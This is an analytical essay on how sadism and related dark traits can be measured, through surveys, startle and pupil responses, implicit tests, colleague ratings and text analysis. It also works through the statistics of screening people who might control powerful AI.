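Lie scales and forced-choice questions do not help if people are sincerely wrong about themselves. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who wrote an influential early description of psychopathy, thought that psychopaths could not see themselves as others see them. Later research suggests that people high in dark traits have at least some insight, since their descriptions of themselves partly agree with those given by people who know them. The agreement is stronger for callousness than for entitlement.

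Many people with dark traits don't admire them. Sharpe and colleagues (2023) asked people how likable they found various dark traits. Those who had more of a trait disliked it less than others did, but on average they still rated it below the midpoint of the scale. Someone who knows he is callous and wishes he weren't might admit it in an anonymous survey but hide it from an employer.

Narcissism seems to involve more self-deception. In private tests, with nobody to impress, narcissistic people are more likely than others to claim knowledge they don't have. Jones and Paulhus found a weaker form of the same tendency in psychopathic people. A person who needs to believe he is exceptionally good may sincerely deny being cruel.

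Another advantage of items about pleasure is that respondents only have to notice their own amusement, not judge their conduct. Suppose Viktor, a senior surgeon, humiliates trainees and believes he is toughening them up. He would honestly deny being cruel, but he might agree that he finds it funny when a trainee panics. Even these items would fail if he had persuaded himself that his pleasure was satisfaction at good teaching.

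### Careless answers and rare traits

The best-known figures on how many people endorse malicious statements come from the 16-item questionnaire for D, the disposition thought to underlie the dark traits. Moshagen and colleagues have made public the answers of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. One item, which *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* quotes in full, is about wanting to "make some people suffer" even if it means joining them in hell. In the public data, 10.3% agreed and 6.4% strongly agreed, nearly 17% in total. Another item is about taking a punch so that a disliked person gets two, and 13.4% agreed and 7.7% strongly agreed, about 21% in total. These percentages are not adjusted to match the population of each country.

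Some of these people may not have read the question. Someone who picks one of five answers at random will choose "agree" or "strongly agree" two times out of five. If a share c of respondents answer at random and a share p of the rest truly agree, then

observed agreement = (1 − c) × p + c × 2/5

If 4% of respondents answer at random, and 40% of random answers count as agreement, careless respondents add .04 × .40, or 1.6 percentage points, to the agreement rate. For a statement that only 2% of careful respondents agree with, the observed rate is then .96 × 2% + 1.6%, or about 3.5%. Nearly half of those who seem to agree are careless respondents, whom a researcher could mistake for members of a rare malicious group.

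Removing the same 4% who answer at random barely changes the larger figures. Agreement with the statement about hell drops from 16.7% to (16.7 − 1.6) / .96, or 15.7%, and the figure for the punch drops from 21.1% to 20.3%. About 42% of respondents would have to answer at random to produce all of the 16.7%, which is hard to believe of people who agreed to fill in 16 short items.

Some people tick the same answer all the way down, and others give outrageous answers as a joke, so careless answers aren't always random. If 4% of respondents agreed with the statement about hell for such reasons, they would add 4 percentage points instead of 1.6, and the true figure among the rest would be about 13%, still a substantial minority.

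According to *Item Response Theory Analysis of the Dark Factor of Personality Scale*, eight of the scale's 16 items are reverse-scored. In the public data, 11.8% of respondents disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable, and 11.4% disagreed that they find it hard to see someone suffer. Habitual agreement can't explain these answers, because people who agree out of habit would have agreed with both statements. However, both items measure callousness rather than pleasure in others' suffering.

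People also agree with a single alarming statement much more often than they score high overall. On the Dark Factor project's website, which more than two million people have used, only about 3% of visitors average 4 or more out of 5. So most people who say they would go to hell to make someone suffer probably give milder answers to other items.

Careless answers can even make unrelated traits look related. Suppose two ten-item scales measure traits that have nothing to do with each other, and honest people average 1.3 on both, with a standard deviation of .5. People who answer at random average about 3 on both. If they make up 4% of the sample, they create a covariance (a measure of how far two sets of scores vary together) of

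.04 × .96 × (3 − 1.3)² = .11

Each scale has a variance of about .36, so their correlation is .11 / .36, or about .31. Careless answers could produce part of the overlap between sadism and psychopathy in online surveys, unless the researchers first remove careless respondents, as Kowalski and colleagues did.

Asking about the same thing more than once makes careless answers much easier to screen out. A person who answers at random has a 40% chance of agreeing with one malicious statement, a 16% chance with two and a 6.4% chance with three. If 4% of respondents are careless and the true rate is 2%, the share of people agreeing with every statement who mean it rises from 55% with one statement to 75% with two and 88% with three, assuming sincere people agree every time. Reversing one of the statements would also catch people who tick the same answer throughout.

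### Anger at wrongdoers

Even a careful answer may not express sadism. The statement about hell refers to "some people" without specifying whom, so one respondent may think of a child murderer and another of an irritating neighbor. The item comes from a measure of amoral and resentful attitudes, not from a sadism scale. The punch item, from the Spitefulness Scale, specifies that the victim is someone the respondent dislikes. Revenge is also a fairly common motive. In a large German household survey in 2021, about 12% of people agreed that they take revenge when they suffer a serious wrong.

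*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, published in early 2026, describes a survey that shows how much careless answers and anger at wrongdoers can affect such figures. In the survey, 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia answered questions about extreme punishment. One item was the statement that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".

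The researchers kept only 1,084 participants, about 35% of the total. They removed people who failed either of two attention checks, gave an impossible age or admitted to answering dishonestly. They also checked for contradictions between two questions, which asked what percentage of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and, a few questions later, what percentage deserves unbearable pain forever. The two answers shouldn't add up to more than 100%, and the researchers excluded anyone whose total exceeded 110%.

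Among those who remained, 18–20% of Americans and Britons agreed with creating hell, compared with 51–57% in the other four countries. The researchers then counted only people who also chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and who thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it. This reduced the figures to 11–14% in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. In Pakistan, the first condition reduced the share from 51% to 25%, and the second reduced it to 10.5%.

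The extra conditions are a strong safeguard against random answers. Three of the seven answers to the statement about hell counted as agreement, so a random respondent had a 43% chance of agreeing. "Forever" was one of 11 options, and nearly any position on the percentage slider was at least 1%. The chance of meeting all three conditions at random was therefore about 3/7 × 1/11, or 4%. Clare_Diane reports that the proportion meeting all three stayed much the same without the attention checks. The conditions are less effective against people who always pick the most extreme option, since "forever" was the last option.

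Differences between the countries are harder to interpret. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample passed the initial checks, and the American and British participants in these comparisons came from a different recruitment website than the rest. Translation may also have changed what the statements meant.

Agreement with creating hell correlated only .25 with everyday sadism. The researchers measured sadism with an eight-item version of the ASP, chosen because none of its items concern people who deserve to suffer. Some people who want eternal punishment may be sadists looking for an excuse, but most of the variation in the answers must have other sources, such as moral outrage, religious belief or random error. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also suggests that people who answer quickly may treat the question as "Evil people: yay or boo?" and just express disapproval.

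Some people who say they want someone to suffer might be appalled if anyone acted on their answer. A survey could explore this by asking whom they had in mind, and whether they would still want that person to suffer if he turned out to have done nothing wrong.

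## Measures that do not rely on self-description

People can lie on a questionnaire or be wrong about themselves. Some researchers therefore record reflexes, reaction times and brain activity, which people find hard to control. Others rely on acquaintances' reports, staged situations or a person's everyday writing. Psychologists have used many of these methods to study psychopathy, but seldom to study everyday sadism.

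### Startle

A sudden loud noise makes people blink, and most people blink harder if they are already frightened or disgusted. Researchers measure the blink with electrodes placed over the muscle around the eye. General startle is the average strength of a person's blinks. Aversive startle potentiation, or ASP, is the increase caused by something unpleasant:

ASP = average blink during unpleasant pictures − average blink during pleasant and neutral pictures

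Unpleasant pictures usually strengthen people's startle reflex, an effect called aversive startle potentiation (ASP). Criminals with high psychopathy scores tend to have low ASP, apparently because the pictures don't disturb them. Sadistic people might have low ASP for the same reason, or because they enjoy the pictures, since pleasant feelings weaken the reflex.

Buckels and colleagues tested this in their two 2023 startle studies of Canadian students. They combined unselected students (94 in the first study and 152 in the second) with extra students recruited from the top and bottom fifths for sadism (66 and 92).

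In the first study, students looked at 24 pictures for four seconds each while noises or puffs of air startled them. The unpleasant pictures did not strengthen the students' startle blink, so the researchers could analyze only general startle. More sadistic students startled less (r = −.27), and sadism was the only one of the four dark traits that predicted startle when all were in the same regression. However, men startled less than women and scored 1.67 standard deviations higher on sadism. With gender held constant, the link between sadism and startle was no longer significant (p = .10).

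For the second study, the researchers arranged the pictures in sequences of eight that grew steadily more intense, and played the noise during the last one. This time, unpleasant pictures did strengthen the blink. The table gives some of the correlations for the 244 students, including those with a single question, "Are you easily startled?" Correlations of about .13 or more in either direction are statistically significant.

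| Questionnaire | General startle | ASP | Says they startle easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD4 sadism | −.15 | −.06 | −.27 |
| SSIS | −.03 | −.17 | −.18 |
| VAST, total | −.15 | −.21 | −.39 |
| VAST, direct sadism | −.11 | −.21 | −.34 |
| VAST, vicarious sadism | −.15 | −.16 | −.35 |
| SD4 psychopathy | −.18 | −.18 | −.30 |
| TriPM psychopathy, total | −.15 | −.20 | −.37 |

The SD4's correlations with general startle again disappeared when the researchers controlled for gender. The correlations of the SSIS and the VAST with ASP became slightly weaker but remained significant. In a regression that included both direct and vicarious sadism, only direct sadism predicted ASP. The SD4's sadism items did not predict ASP, which Buckels and colleagues suggest may be because they are milder than the SSIS items.

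Little in these results is specific to sadism. Psychopathy scales predicted ASP about as well as sadism scales did, and when all four SD4 traits were in the same regression, only psychopathy predicted it. Defending sadism as a separate trait would require knowing whether the VAST or the SSIS predicted ASP among people with equal psychopathy scores, but Buckels and colleagues don't report this.

The study also had little chance of detecting pleasure. Pleasant pictures should have weakened the blink, but students blinked about as hard during them (6.06 on the logarithmic scale) as during neutral pictures (6.11). If pleasant pictures have no visible effect on startle, a sadist's enjoyment of unpleasant ones may not have one either. Callousness alone could explain the low ASP.

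ASP would be a very weak test of any one person. With a correlation of −.21 and bell-shaped scores, about 29% of the people in the lowest fifth for ASP would be in the top fifth for sadism, compared with 20% of people picked at random. The 29% figure is slightly optimistic, because recruiting extra high and low scorers tends to inflate correlations.

Asking students whether they startled easily gave a much stronger correlation with the VAST (−.39) than measuring their reflexes did. Students who like to seem tough may deny being jumpy and also agree with cruel statements, which would strengthen the correlation without making the question a better test of sadism.

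A startle reflex is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer, but people can look away from the pictures or think about something else. The students in the first study knew that a memory test would follow, which gave them a reason to pay attention, but the second study had no such test. Paramedics and fans of horror films might also have a low ASP because they are used to seeing blood.

The consistency of ASP scores is also unclear. *Empirically based comparisons of the reliability and validity of common quantification approaches* examined a related task, in which people expect an electric shock. The internal consistency of the startle increase was .90 when researchers used the raw difference, .84 when they used the percentage change and .69 when they standardized each person's blinks first. These figures are encouraging, but the threat of a shock probably has a stronger effect than a picture.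 As with noise blasts, the scoring method makes a large difference.

### Pupils

Pupils widen when people see or hear something emotionally arousing. The response is automatic and fast, and it seems to be more dependable than sweating, an older measure of arousal. Burley, Gray and Snowden (2018), in *Emotional Modulation of the Pupil Response in Psychopathy*, cite research in which 92% of healthy volunteers had larger pupils when looking at emotional pictures than at neutral ones, while 67% sweated more.

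Burley and colleagues studied 82 men in secure psychiatric hospitals in the United Kingdom. Trained raters had scored the men on the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, mostly from their files, so the scores depended little on what the men said about themselves. The men looked at gray pictures matched for brightness, since a brighter picture would shrink the pupil whatever it showed. They also listened to sounds and watched videos of faces changing expression.

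Men who scored higher on the interpersonal and emotional side of psychopathy, which includes grandiosity and callousness, responded less to unpleasant pictures (r = −.23) but normally to pleasant ones. They also responded less to angry faces (r = −.24) but, unexpectedly, more to happy ones (r = .34). The weaker responses to unpleasant material appeared only in the first two seconds, so these men may react late rather than not at all. Their scores were unrelated to how they responded to sounds, and scores for impulsive and antisocial behavior were unrelated to the responses.

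The evidence for the main result is thin. Burley and colleagues report a p-value of .02 for the correlation of −.23, but with 79 usable participants a two-sided test gives about .04, and they ran many such tests. Also, 61% of the men were taking antipsychotic drugs. The researchers still found the same pattern when they allowed for medication, and a stronger one (r = −.55) among the roughly 40 men without a psychotic disorder.

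Gillespie, Rotshtein and colleagues (2019), in *Pupil reactivity to emotional faces among convicted violent offenders*, studied male prisoners with histories of serious sexual or violent offenses. Other researchers have cited their work as evidence that psychopathic traits go with weaker bodily responses to emotion, but results with faces vary. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role*, a 2025 scoping review, found three pupil studies of this kind. In one, psychopathic traits went with weaker responses to angry and happy faces. In another, people high in meanness responded less to fearful, sad and happy faces. In the third, psychopathy made no significant difference.

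Outside hospitals and prisons, results are also inconsistent. *As Far as the Eye Can See*, an earlier study of 102 people by Burley, Gray and Snowden, found no relationship between psychopathic traits and the pupil's response to pictures, faces or sounds. But in *A reduction in the pupil's response to affective sounds in psychopathy*, Gray, McKinnon and Snowden (2022) found that among 120 healthy young men, the pupils of the more callous men responded less to unpleasant sounds, such as a person screaming. Sounds were the only material that had made no difference among the psychiatric patients.

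All of these studies concern psychopathy, and it isn't clear what their results imply for sadism. Pupils widen in response to both pleasant and unpleasant things, especially threats, sex and violence. A sadist thrilled by a picture of someone in pain might therefore have the same wide pupils as a kind person horrified by it. If so, a test that screened for weak pupil responses would miss the sadist.

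Measuring startle as well could help. If the theories behind both measures are right, they should distinguish three reactions to another person's suffering.

| Reaction | Pupil | Startle |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Widens | Gets stronger |
| Indifference | Changes little | Changes little |
| Pleasure | Widens | Gets weaker |

To separate enjoyment of others' suffering from callousness, researchers could select people who are equally callous but differ in how much they say they enjoy suffering, then measure their pupil and startle responses on separate trials. The pictures would need to show people in pain, because unpleasant pictures in general also include snakes and dirty toilets, which a sadist has no special reason to like.

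### Reaction times and brain activity

One reaction-time task comes closer to measuring pleasure in violence. Reidy, Zeichner and Seibert (2011), in *Unprovoked Aggression*, showed 137 men violent photographs and then timed how quickly they recognized words on a screen. People tend to recognize words faster when the words match their mood, so the researchers treated fast responses to happiness words as a sign that a man had enjoyed the photographs. The men then competed in a game that let them attack an opponent.

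People who recognized happiness words faster were more likely to attack without provocation. The emotional detachment of psychopathy also predicted unprovoked attacks, and each did so independently of the other. According to *Psychopathy and Sadism*, psychopathy explained only 3% of the variation in this measure of sadism, or a correlation of about .17. With questionnaires, the latent correlation between the two traits was at least .94.

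The reaction-time task may therefore measure a pleasure that questionnaires largely miss. But a noisy measure would also correlate weakly with psychopathy, whatever it measured. Some men may have arrived in a good mood, or found the violent photographs unpleasant and felt relieved when they ended. To rule this out, researchers could time the same men after neutral photographs and compare the results.

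Implicit association tests are more common. In one version, people sort words as fast as they can with two keys. At first the same key is for words about themselves and words about kindness, and later it is for words about themselves and words about cruelty. The usual score is

D = (average time in one pairing − average time in the other) / standard deviation of all the times

Suppose Irene takes an average of 700 milliseconds to respond when "me" shares a key with "kind" and 900 when it shares a key with "cruel". If her response times have a standard deviation of 250, her score is (900 − 700) / 250, or .80, which suggests that she associates herself more with kindness than with cruelty.

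Implicit tests appeal to researchers because psychopathic people may give false answers on questionnaires and deceive the people who rate them, as Pink (2024) argues in *Implicit measurement of psychopathic traits as predictors of impulsivity and fearlessness*. In *The implicit measurement of psychopathy*, Pink, Snowden and Gray (2023) used three such tests, for boldness, meanness and disinhibition.

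An implicit association test measures how people see themselves, and a cruel person may see himself as kind. In *In the I of the beholder* (2024), highly psychopathic offenders seemed to associate themselves less with antisocial behavior than other offenders did, though not in all of the paper's studies. Scores also changed too much between sittings, and the researchers found no support for using the tests clinically. *Exploring the Relationship between Callous-Unemotional Traits and Implicit Attitudes toward Violence* (2023) tested young people with and without criminal records. Callous traits were not consistently related to implicit attitudes toward violence in either group.

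Few studies have used brain measures to study everyday sadism. *Psychopathy and Sadism* includes one that used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. With 50 participants, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation was about .39 or larger. PsyPost's *A core trait of psychopathy has a strange link* describes an EEG study in which people high in meanness had a weaker brain response to faces, whether angry, fearful, happy or neutral. Because the weaker response was not specific to any expression, it doesn't show how these people react to suffering in particular.

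Some brain responses to emotional pictures are stable, but a stable response could still be useless for detecting sadism. *Temporal Stability of Neural Markers of Motivated and Voluntary Attention* (December 2025) reports the retest reliability, across two sessions, of the difference between people's EEG responses to emotional and neutral pictures. For erotic pictures, reliability was .91 for an early response and .61 for a later one.

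### Colleagues and records

People who live or work with someone see how that person behaves outside of tests. A subordinate, for example, may notice that a manager smiles when someone cries. As noted earlier, acquaintances' descriptions of people high in dark traits partly agree with those people's self-descriptions. The disagreements could be even more useful, because they may reveal that someone is hiding something.

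One rater may hold a grudge, so it helps to ask several. The formula for alpha works for raters as well as for questionnaire items. If two colleagues' ratings of the same person typically correlate at .30, the average of five colleagues' ratings has a reliability of (5 × .30) / (1 + 4 × .30), or .68. But averaging can't remove an error that all the colleagues share, such as one from a false rumor they have all heard, so their ratings can agree and still be wrong.

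Many companies already use 360-degree reviews, in which a person's superiors, peers and subordinates all rate them. Clare Diane Harris (the Clare_Diane quoted earlier) at first dismissed these reviews as a way to detect malevolent people, because someone charming or intelligent enough could win over or threaten the raters. Another participant in the discussion objected that, in their experience, such people struggle to avoid detection and have to keep changing their social circles, so a review could catch at least those who do.

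Harris largely accepted this for people without much power. She still worried that subordinates of a powerful person may stay silent if they think the person could work out who had criticized them and retaliate. Narcissistic people may also have devoted followers whose praise drowns out the complaints. She thought reviews would work better if they guaranteed anonymity and their readers knew that some personalities divide opinion.

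Both sides argue from experience and reasoning rather than data, but a simple calculation supports Harris's point about divided opinion. Suppose ten colleagues rate how much Helen enjoys humiliating people, from 1 to 5. Seven admirers each give her a 1 and three victims each give her a 5, for an average of 2.2. Omar, who is merely tactless, gets eight 2s and two 3s, which also average 2.2, so the averages alone don't distinguish him from Helen. If Helen's three victims are too frightened to reply, her average drops to 1.0 and she appears kinder than Omar.

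Reviewers should look at the spread of ratings and at who declined to answer, and shouldn't let the person being rated choose the raters. Former subordinates may be especially informative, since they have less to fear. A wide spread doesn't prove cruelty, because a manager who exposes a fraud may also have both admirers and bitter enemies.

Records of past conduct, such as complaints, court cases and dismissals, are harder to influence on the day of a test. Security clearances already involve checking them. But records contain only what someone noticed and was willing to report, so a skillful or powerful person may have a clean file. They also seldom establish the motive. Three complaints of bullying might result from sadism, ambition, a bad temper or an unpopular restructuring.

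### Staged temptations

Some police forces run covert integrity tests that stage a situation to see whether an officer behaves honestly. For example, an actor might hand in a wallet full of cash. The officer doesn't know it's a test, so they have no special reason to behave well. A similar test for cruelty might leave an officer alone with an actor playing a helpless and irritating prisoner.

Suppose a cruel officer would mistreat the actor 20% of the time and a decent officer 1% of the time. With five independent tests instead of one, the share of cruel officers who fail at least one would rise from 20% to 67% (1 − .80⁵), but about 5% of decent officers would too (1 − .99⁵). A force would therefore need to look at how often an officer failed, and each extra test would take more staff time and make officers more likely to discover the testing.

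Once officers expect tests, they may treat every prisoner well in case one is an actor. This is good for prisoners, but it makes cruel officers harder to identify. A cruel officer could pass every test for years before reaching a position with no supervision.

The ethical problems are also more serious than with a wallet. Even if an actor only pretends to be in pain, researchers would be tempting people to commit what they believe is a real assault. They might also provoke some people who would never have sought out a victim. Like the money games, the staged situation records harm but does not show whether the person enjoyed it. Harris presents integrity tests as a way to detect related faults, such as dishonesty and selfishness, rather than sadism itself.

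### Writing and speech

A computer program can also estimate someone's traits from what they write or say. In the older approach, researchers collect texts from people who have completed a personality questionnaire and train a program to find words and phrases that go with high scores. A large language model can instead rate the person directly from the texts. Sadism might well show in writing, since sadism scores strongly predict online trolling.

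Researchers usually check a program's ratings of cruelty against questionnaire scores, but this can be misleading. If a cruel person denies his cruelty on the questionnaire, a program that correctly rates him as cruel will appear to be wrong. A program trained on these scores could even learn to give people who deny their cruelty falsely low ratings.

A high accuracy figure may also be uninformative when few people in a sample are highly sadistic. If 5% are, a program that labels nobody as sadistic is right 95% of the time. A useful report would give both the share of sadistic people the program detects and the share of other people it wrongly flags.

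The choice of text also matters. A speechwriter may have written a chief executive's speeches, and anyone can ask a chatbot to make a letter sound kinder. Private messages would be more revealing, but few people would agree to hand them over. A program could also misclassify a crime novelist's imagination or a nurse's dark humor as evidence of a wish to see people suffer.

### Whether several weak measures add up to a strong one

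William McAuliffe wrote his doctorate on how to keep people's efforts to look good from distorting measures of prosocial and antisocial traits. He began with high hopes for better behavioral tasks and the analysis of open-ended text, but became much more pessimistic. In an exchange with Harris, he argued that measures that are harder to game are also much noisier, so questionnaires still tend to predict individual behavior better, despite their biases. A stronger signal might require collecting, without permission, everything a person has written online, which he thought would conflict with other values.

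Harris agreed that questionnaires are unsuitable for screening, but thought that researchers could combine several measures that are hard to game, such as startle, pupil responses and EEG. Each might be too weak to use alone, but if their errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel out. She compared this to diagnosing epilepsy, where EEG and brain scans together are more useful than either alone. She also noted that a test for a few very powerful positions could be expensive.

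The arithmetic shows what her proposal requires. If each of k measures correlates r with sadism, and the measures correlate r̄ with one another on average, their combined score correlates with sadism at

R = r × √k / √[1 + (k − 1) × r̄]

If the measures have nothing in common except sadism, r̄ equals r². The table uses an assumed correlation of .20 between each measure and sadism, about the size of the best startle results.

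| Number of measures | Errors unrelated (r̄ = .04) | Errors partly shared (r̄ = .30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
| 5 | .42 | .30 |
| 10 | .54 | .33 |
| 20 | .67 | .35 |

Harris is right that weak measures can add up to a fairly good one if their errors are unrelated, though it would take about 20 of them. If the measures share errors, the combined score's correlation with the trait can't exceed .20 / √.30, or about .37, however many measures researchers add.

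The second startle study gives a small example of the gain from combining measures. General startle correlated −.15 with the VAST, and ASP correlated −.21. The two were almost unrelated (r = −.04), so together they would correlate about .26 with the VAST. But men startle less than women and tend to score higher on sadism, so part of the improvement may reflect sex differences.

Errors in the measures Harris lists are likely to overlap. Startle, pupil and EEG tests often use the same kinds of upsetting pictures, so a combat veteran, a distracted person or someone on sedatives could respond weakly to all of them. The tests may also all measure callousness rather than sadism, in which case combining them would measure callousness more precisely. Harris says she doesn't know whether measures with unrelated errors exist.

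Repeating a noisy measure can also help, though it removes only random error. *Test-retest reliability of a smartphone-based approach-avoidance task* reports that people's tendency to approach or avoid emotional faces had a reliability of only .25 from one sitting to another, but .73 when researchers averaged several sittings. By the formula for alpha, reaching .73 takes about eight sittings, which would be feasible for a few important positions, as Harris suggests.

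McAuliffe's objection is therefore strong against any single measure available now, but it doesn't rule out combining measures. His comparison also depends on how much people stand to gain by lying. A questionnaire may predict behavior better on average and still miss the few people who have the most reason to lie. Startle and pupil studies haven't shown that their measures can identify those people either, because participants had little to gain by hiding anything.

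A direct test would have people answer an anonymous questionnaire, then answer it again months later as applicants for a job they wanted. A code would let researchers match the two sets of answers without learning anyone's name. Some people who had admitted to enjoying cruelty would now deny it. The researchers could then check whether startle, pupil responses and colleagues' ratings distinguished these people from applicants who had denied it both times.

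## Screening people who might direct powerful AI

Some people who worry about advanced AI want to test the personalities of those who will control it. Althaus and Baumann (2020) make the case for this in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They call people "malevolent" if they show clear signs of at least some highly elevated Dark Tetrad traits, and their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They fear that a similar person with very advanced AI could do even more harm, perhaps permanently.

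They therefore want researchers to develop manipulation-proof measures, meaning tests that a clever person can't easily cheat, though they accept that no such test exists yet. Governments and companies could use them to screen candidates for positions such as head of government or chief executive.

They give several reasons why AI raises the stakes. A reckless head of an AI project might ignore warning signs and skip precautions. Someone comfortable making threats might let a conflict escalate. A sadistic person might use the technology to cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. Some proposed ways of training AI also rely on people to judge what the system does, so their character could affect how the system turns out.

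By 2024, supporters of screening had extended the idea to politicians, civil servants and the staff of AI laboratories. They suggested trying the tests at sympathetic charities and smaller AI companies before the leading laboratories. An employer could reject everyone above a certain score or consider the score alongside other information. It could test people when they apply, before a promotion or at a regular review. Testing applicants looks easiest, because turning down an applicant is simpler than dismissing an employee, but it would miss company founders, who don't apply for their jobs.

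The case for screening depends on four claims. Dangerous traits must be common enough to matter, and they must help people gain power, or at least not hold them back. Tests must detect the traits even in people who want to hide them. Finally, someone must be able and willing to act on the results.

### How common the traits are, and whether they help people gain power

Even a small group may well include someone with a rare trait. If 3% of people have the trait, a random group of 20 has a 46% chance (1 − .97²⁰) of including at least one of them. If 1% have it, the chance is 18%.

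Nobody knows what percentage of people are sadistic, because it depends on the cut-off. Estimates for psychopathy show how large the uncertainty can be. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% were psychopathic, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 7.9%. The estimate was only 1.2% in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, but 12.9% in some occupational groups, including managers and executives. These figures also include people who are indifferent to suffering but don't enjoy it.

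Althaus and Baumann suggest that people with dark traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, and they list many cruel dictators. But a list of cruel dictators leaves out kinder rulers and cruel people who never gained power. Althaus and Baumann do mention some rulers who governed fairly well within autocratic systems, including Marcus Aurelius and Mikhail Gorbachev, to argue that a ruler's personality makes a difference even when the system stays much the same.

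Surveys of politicians provide more direct evidence. In a 2022 study, Maier and colleagues gave German candidates for state parliaments a six-item measure of D, the disposition thought to underlie the dark traits. On a five-point scale, the candidates scored about .5 to .7 points higher than German students in other research. Age is unlikely to explain the gap, since older people tend to score lower. But the two groups answered different sets of items, which could explain part of it.

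The traits also differ in how they might help someone gain power. Narcissism and Machiavellianism often involve a strong desire for fame or power. Psychopathic people can be bold and charming, but the impulsive side of psychopathy is associated with imprisonment and homelessness. How sadism or spite would help is much less clear. Enjoying a rival's humiliation doesn't make anyone better at raising money or winning votes, and sadism may be linked to a desire for dominance only because sadistic people tend to have other dark traits too. There is therefore stronger evidence that ambitious, manipulative people rise to power than that sadistic people do.

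### The Short Dark Tetrad as a screen for cheats

The puzzle study by Rassin and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is the only study covered here that directly tests the Short Dark Tetrad as a screening tool, and it screened for cheating rather than cruelty. Each of its 20 puzzles showed 12 numbers, and participants had 30 seconds to find two that added up to exactly 10. The best performers would enter a lottery for ten prizes of €10. The last seven puzzles had no solution, so anyone who reported solving more than 13 had presumably exaggerated. Seventy-four of the 751 participants did so.

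On a sadism scale from 7 to 35, the cheats averaged 18.6 and the others 15.7. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the groups' scores overlapped heavily. If the scores roughly followed bell curves, a randomly chosen cheat would outscore a randomly chosen honest participant about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless test. A cut-off of 20 would flag about 30 of the 74 cheats, but also about 131 of the 677 others. A higher cut-off would flag fewer honest people but miss more cheats. Rassin and colleagues concluded that no cut-off was useful.

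They suggest using likelihood ratios instead:

likelihood ratio = share of cheats with a given score / share of other people with that score

Psychopathy scores from 27 to 31 were about six times as common among the cheats (four of 74, or 5.4%) as among the others (six of 677, or 0.9%). A screener who flagged everyone in this range would flag ten people, four of them cheats, and would miss the other 70 cheats.

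A ratio of six is easy to misread as meaning that a high scorer is six times as likely to cheat as to be honest. As Rassin and colleagues point out, this would be true only if half of all people cheated. To find the actual chance, a screener has to start from the odds before the test:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The odds that a participant had cheated were 74 / 677, or .11. Multiplying by 6.1 gives odds of .67, or a probability of 40%. In similar studies, an average of 48% of participants lie, and at that base rate the probability for the same score would be 85%. If only 3% cheated, it would be 16%.

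Scores outside the range are almost uninformative. Their likelihood ratio is (1 − .054) / (1 − .009), or about .95, which lowers the probability of cheating from 9.9% to 9.4%. An employer who rejected the ten flagged people and hired the other 741 would hire nearly the same proportion of cheats as one who hired everyone.

Rassin and colleagues compare the ratio of six with about two for a common method of analyzing what witnesses say, and about one for reading their body language. This comparison favors the questionnaire, because the six applies only to the roughly 1% of people who score in that range, while the other two are averages over all cases. The six is also very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1.8 to 21, because only four cheats and six other people scored in the range. The researchers also seem to have picked the range after seeing the scores, which tends to exaggerate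 a result.

The puzzle task has weaknesses too. Some of the 74 may have honestly miscounted, and some people who claimed 13 or fewer may have exaggerated. Among the cheats, those with higher psychopathy or narcissism scores exaggerated more (r = .34 and .31), but sadism was not significantly related to the size of the lie (r = .15). More importantly, lying about a puzzle for a chance at €10 is very different from abusing great power. The questionnaire answers also had no consequences for the participants.

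### What a positive result would mean

Suppose researchers developed a much better test. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the trait whom it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of people without the trait whom it clears, is 90%. If p is the base rate, the chance that a flagged person has the trait is

p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

The table applies this to 1,000 candidates, 30 of whom (3%) have the trait. In the last column, many of those 30 conceal it, which reduces the sensitivity to 30%.

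| | Little concealment | Much concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the trait | 24 | 9 |
| Flagged, without the trait | 97 | 97 |
| Cleared, with the trait | 6 | 21 |
| Chance that a flagged person has the trait | 20% | 8% |
| Chance that a cleared person has the trait | 0.7% | 2.3% |

Even with little concealment, only about one flagged person in five has the trait, because people without it are so common that the 10% of them who are wrongly flagged outnumber everyone who has it. With concealment, the figure falls to about one in twelve, and a candidate who passes still has a 2.3% chance of having the trait, compared with 3% for someone untested.

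Screening results would improve if dark traits do help people rise. Suppose people with the trait were three times as likely as others to become candidates for the top job. About 8.5% of candidates would then have it, instead of 3%, and with little concealment the chance that a flagged candidate had the trait would rise from 20% to 43%.

A second test would also help. If it were as accurate as the first, and the two tests made unrelated errors, about two-thirds of the people who failed both would have the trait. But only 64% of those with the trait would fail both, and the tests' errors would probably overlap. A more practical option is to use the first test only to decide whom to investigate further. An investigator could then look for complaints, court records and former subordinates, which would be too expensive for all 1,000 candidates.

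Supporters of screening can reply that a test doesn't need to be right most of the time if a bad appointment would be catastrophic. If q is the chance that a flagged person has the trait, H the harm from appointing someone who has it, and C the cost of rejecting someone who does not, rejection makes sense when

H / C > (1 − q) / q

If q is 20%, the harm has to be more than four times the cost, and if q is 8.5%, more than about 11 times. Either condition could easily hold for the head of a project to build extremely powerful AI, but might not for a junior programmer whose work several colleagues check. This is a good argument for starting with the few most powerful positions.

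However, the argument assumes that another suitable candidate is available and that someone can enforce the rejection. It also equates the trait with the danger, but some people with a high sadism score will never do serious harm. H should therefore be an average that includes them, and nobody has the data to estimate that average.

### Founders and heads of state

Most of the evidence on these tests comes from students, online workers and other volunteers. Founders and heads of state differ from these groups in ways that could make the tests less accurate.

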